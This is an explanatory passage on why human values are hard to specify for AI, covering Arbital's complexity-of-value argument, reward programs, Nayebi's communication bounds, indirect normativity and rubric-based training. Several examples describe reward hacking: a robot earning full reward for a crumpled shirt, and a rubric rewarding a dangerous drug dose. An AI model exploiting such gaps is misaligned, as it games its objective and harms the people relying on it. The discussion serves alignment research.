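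Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, breaks this conclusion down into several claims, one of which is that human values consist of many independent facts. The entry quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Freedom, for example, doesn't reduce to happiness. People often pursue freedom because it makes them happy, but a powerful agent that cared only about happiness could produce more of it by creating a great many brains set to maximum happiness.

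Another claim is that no simple principle generates the whole list. Arbital supports this with a counting argument. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bytes but far fewer programs of 990 bytes or less, so fewer than one string in 10²⁴ can be shortened by even 10 bytes. (The entry gives the much weaker figure of one in 1,024.)

This argument is weak on its own. Almost every way of labelling the 2⁷³⁷²⁸ images is also impossible to compress, yet a small network approximates the labelling Kumar wants. Human values aren't a random string either, and some may follow from others in ways nobody has noticed. Better evidence comes from repeated failures to reduce all values to one principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce them to pleasure. The entry acknowledges that no single demonstration rules out every such proposal.

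The entry also claims that values are fragile. If an exact description takes 1,000 bytes, an AI that has only 950 of them may achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent. Whether this happens depends on how the parts combine. Suppose the description has 20 parts of 50 bytes each, and the AI ignores one of them. If each part contributes between 0 and 5 points to a total of 100, the AI can still achieve 95. If the total is instead the product of 20 scores between 0 and 1, it can fall to 0. Arbital's example is consciousness, which fits the second case because a life with everything else is worth nothing if nobody is conscious to experience it. Omitting adventure from Frankena's list might be more like the first.

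The claim concerns an AI that has to do right in general without learning anything more from people, so it doesn't show that every want is complicated. But even a limited task can involve many values. In a discussion below the entry, one participant asked how to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxy with pink cars. The instruction is short, but a powerful agent would also need the exceptions that its user takes for granted.

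One reply is that a machine can learn what nobody can write out, as it did with digits. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett considered whether value alignment might be easier than some researchers had thought, since GPT-4 followed directions and acted within moral constraints fairly well. If a model can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people can, designers can use its answers in place of the table.

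In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky replied to readers who thought he had predicted that AI would be unable to understand human values. He wrote that his argument was about what an AI must value, not what it can predict. Both sides may be right, because a model that judges outcomes well provides a specification but doesn't ensure that an agent trained on its judgements will value the same outcomes. The participants also disagreed about what "human values" meant. Some meant the answers people give when asked, and others meant what people would endorse after ideal reflection, which is harder to get from a model.

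### Goals as programs

Some goals people invent for themselves can be written as short programs. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into a programming language they had designed for them. Each program defines what the player has to do and how to count points. Some also define how to set up the room and when the game ends.

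In a simple throwing game, the player holds a ball, then it flies through the air and lands in a bin. An interpreter checks a record of play for that sequence and adds a point each time it occurs. The score depends on the order of events, so a Markov reward function would need a state that records which stage of the sequence each throw has reached.

The programs reuse many of the same parts. The researchers counted 126 kinds of structure, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common accounted for 47.5 per cent of all occurrences, while half of the 126 appeared only once. A language with ready-made parts for holding, throwing and stacking lets people describe many games briefly, though they still have to spell out the unusual parts.

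To test the translations, the researchers ran the programs on recordings of the participants' play. A supplement to the preprint *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024) reports that 86 of the 98 players satisfied at least one component of their own game's program, and 56 satisfied all of it. This suggests that the programs captured part of what the players meant. But players can fail at a game that the program describes correctly. They can also satisfy a program that omits something they cared about, such as not making a mess.

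The researchers then built a system that searched for new programs resembling the human ones. A separate group of 100 people rated the games. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the participants' games and generated games of similar types, but they rated more unusual generated games as less human-like, at 2.1 out of 5 compared with 2.8 for the participants' games. These ratings are evidence that the language represents common features of people's games, but they do not test whether any one program captures its inventor's goal.

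The researchers also chose goals that suited their method. Every game had to have a score, and they excluded games that were unclear or needed too much interpretation. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to write a program for a goal such as doing well in school, and they suggest using a probability distribution over several programs. This could represent a student who hasn't decided whether friendships matter as much as grades, but the student would still have to choose between studying and seeing friends on a given evening.

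*Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs* reports a 2026 experiment on vaguer goals, in which participants designed chairs and received a score based on other people's consensus. They found the score more useful than unrelated feedback when trying to make a chair look cheerful or dependable, but not when trying to make it unique. One possible reason is that whether a chair is unique depends on what other chairs exist, so a score for its appearance alone leaves out the necessary comparison.

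Language models can now write reward programs from a description of a task. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that a program can be precise and still reward the wrong behaviour if the available measurements omit something important. Suppose a robot has to fold a shirt, and its program can read the positions of the corners but not the creases. The program can give the maximum reward to a crumpled shirt with its corners in the right places. Making the code longer won't help unless the robot gets a way to detect creases.

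Most of the theory of reward functions doesn't address length. Abel and Ho note that accounts of preferences have largely left out description length, and that it would become relevant if theorists started from preferences instead of rewards.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

If a person can't write a want down, an AI may be able to learn it through an exchange of questions and answers. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, calculates how much communication this could take. He first published a version of the analysis in 2025. It has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective f assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents begin with different beliefs about the state and exchange messages until, for every objective and every pair of agents i and k:

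|Eᵢ[f] − Eₖ[f]| ≤ ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ

Eᵢ[f] is the value that agent i expects f to have, given what it has learned. The agents therefore only have to agree on the expected value of each objective to within ε, not on every detail.

Nayebi proves that in some cases, any method of communication needs at least a number of bits proportional to:

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives can therefore double the number of bits required, and doubling the number of agents can quadruple it. The result applies even if the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lose a message. Nayebi argues that if agreement takes this much communication under ideal conditions, people and real AI systems can't expect to do better in the worst case.

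He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. But the formula alone doesn't make a long list of values impractical. With 1,000 objectives, ten agents and a margin of 0.01, it gives 1,000 × 100 × 6.6, or about 660,000 bits, multiplied by an unknown constant. If the constant is around 1, that is about 83 kilobytes. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows exponentially, for example because each state of a complicated world needs its own objective. Yudkowsky and his critics were arguing about whether human values are like that.

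A stronger bound applies to certain kinds of communication, in which each message changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first have to establish a common starting point. This bound also grows with the number of states, D, multiplied by how far apart the agents' initial beliefs were. If every possible image counts as a state, D is 2⁷³⁷²⁸ for the digit reader. People have taught machines to read digits with a few thousand examples, which is consistent with Nayebi's bounds because they are for the hardest cases. Digits have regularities that a learner can use, and a digit reader doesn't have to be right about static.

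For agents with limited computing power, the resources required can grow exponentially with D. Nayebi's proof uses a rare state that agents are unlikely to find by sampling, like the barred seven that a test may miss. He infers that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large enough set of states, and advises developers to focus on the states that matter most for safety. The advice seems sound, but the inference needs a further assumption, because a mistake about a rare state does harm only if an agent reaches that state and the mistake affects what it does there.

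The starting beliefs matter a great deal. In the earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi cites a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that two agents who start with the same beliefs but have different information need at most a constant times 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. With δ and ε both at 0.1, that is 1,000 times the constant.

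A model trained on vast amounts of human writing may start much closer to people's beliefs than an untrained one. In an online discussion, a reader suggested that such a model might need only a short pointer to the values it had already learned about. Nayebi answered that the bound still applies, because the model had to get that information during its earlier training. The reader replied that some bits are much easier to supply than others. Both points are correct, because Nayebi's bound limits total communication, while a designer who starts with an existing model has to supply only what is still missing.

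The analysis also assumes that agents share each objective and differ in their beliefs about the state. This doesn't describe two people who know all the same facts but disagree about whether freedom matters more than security. The model could cover them by treating the correct answer as another unknown fact, but communication can reveal that answer only if one exists.

### Pointing to a want

A description can be short because it refers to something else. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old computer with a command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". After an error, the user could type it and the machine would try to work out the intended command, often successfully. The command could be four letters long because it relied on a program that somebody had written to guess what people meant.

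The digit function also has a short indirect specification, which assigns each image the label that at least nine in ten careful adults would give it, or X if there is no such label. This determines a label for all 2⁷³⁷²⁸ images, provided that somebody specifies which adults and how long they look. To read digits, a machine given this specification would still have to ask people or learn to predict their answers.

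Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies the same approach to human values. Roughly, an AI would aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. This is compatible with his claim that values are complicated. Arbital rules out only simple solutions that aren't "meta", and it counts coherent extrapolated volition as meta because the proposal describes how to find the goal instead of stating it.

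In 2012 Paul Christiano tried to make this kind of specification mathematically exact, using Nick Bostrom's term "indirect normativity". His definition uses data about a particular person's brain to pick out a mathematical model of how that person would think and respond. It then places the modelled person in a simulated setting with practically unlimited time and computing power. After reflecting as much as they like, the person outputs a utility function, U, and the AI's goal is to maximise U.

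U is well defined even if nobody runs this calculation, just as the digits of π are fixed even if nobody has worked them out. The AI would reason about what U probably is. It could be fairly sure, for example, that the person would not choose a function that rewards killing everyone. It also couldn't change U by pressuring anyone, because U depends on a calculation and not on what living people later say.

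These advantages depend on getting the procedure right. The model that best fits the brain data might not behave like the person in such an unfamiliar setting. The person might also become confused or deranged after a million simulated years. U would then still be exactly defined, but it would no longer be what anyone wanted. Sobel's doubts about whether a person's better-informed self can speak for that person apply here too.

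A short pointer captures a want if it leads to a definite answer, the answer is what the person wants, and the agent can learn enough of the answer to act well. The nine-in-ten rule for digits meets all three conditions. "Whatever Joe would choose after thinking it over" may not meet the first, since Joe could choose cake after one line of thought and fruit after another, which would leave open what he wants.

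Christiano's definition probably gives a definite answer, but whether that answer is right depends on how the reflection goes. The designer can therefore postpone the moral questions but must answer others now, such as whose brain to use and what that person may read.

Even a correct pointer can be impossible to follow. Arbital describes a hypothetical program that finds human values by re-running the evolution of intelligent species until one turns out similar to ours. The program would be very short, but it would need unrealistic amounts of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion species of thinking beings.

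### Written principles and grading rubrics

Language model developers now use specifications that are partly descriptions and partly pointers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses written principles to compare answers, and its judgements help to train another model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution of more than 20,000 words for its Claude models. At about six characters per word, that is roughly 120 kilobytes, less than a third of the size of the digit network.

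The constitution can be short because it uses words such as "honest" and "harm", which the model has already learned to interpret from an enormous amount of text. Anyone defining the same standards for a machine with no knowledge of language would have to supply that knowledge as well, so the constitution's length doesn't show that good conduct is simpler than reading digits.

The review *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* points out that nobody can list every possible use and output of a general-purpose model. It also finds that researchers often try to align models with "human values" without specifying what they mean by the term. People can at least read and dispute written principles, though the meaning of a principle such as "respect human values" would depend almost entirely on how the model interprets it.

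Rubrics are more specific. In 2025 and 2026, developers trained models on lists of criteria, often with a separate list for each question, and had another model check which ones an answer met. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about sudden chest pain, and the rubric looks like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance | 5 |
| Asks about other symptoms | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |

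An answer that meets the first and last criteria gets 7 points out of 10, for a reward of 0.7. It gets the same reward if it also recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, because nobody thought to include a criterion about that. The developer can add a penalty for dangerous doses, but other omissions will remain, as they did for the user of the Outcome Pump. A criterion such as "contains nothing a good doctor would object to" covers far more cases because it relies on doctors' judgement, which the grading model then has to predict.

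A rubric defines a reward function only once somebody has chosen a grader to apply it. Suppose two graders agree on each criterion 95 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent. On a rubric with ten criteria, they will agree on all ten about 60 per cent of the time. A developer who replaces one grader with the other therefore trains the model on a different reward function, even though the rubric hasn't changed.
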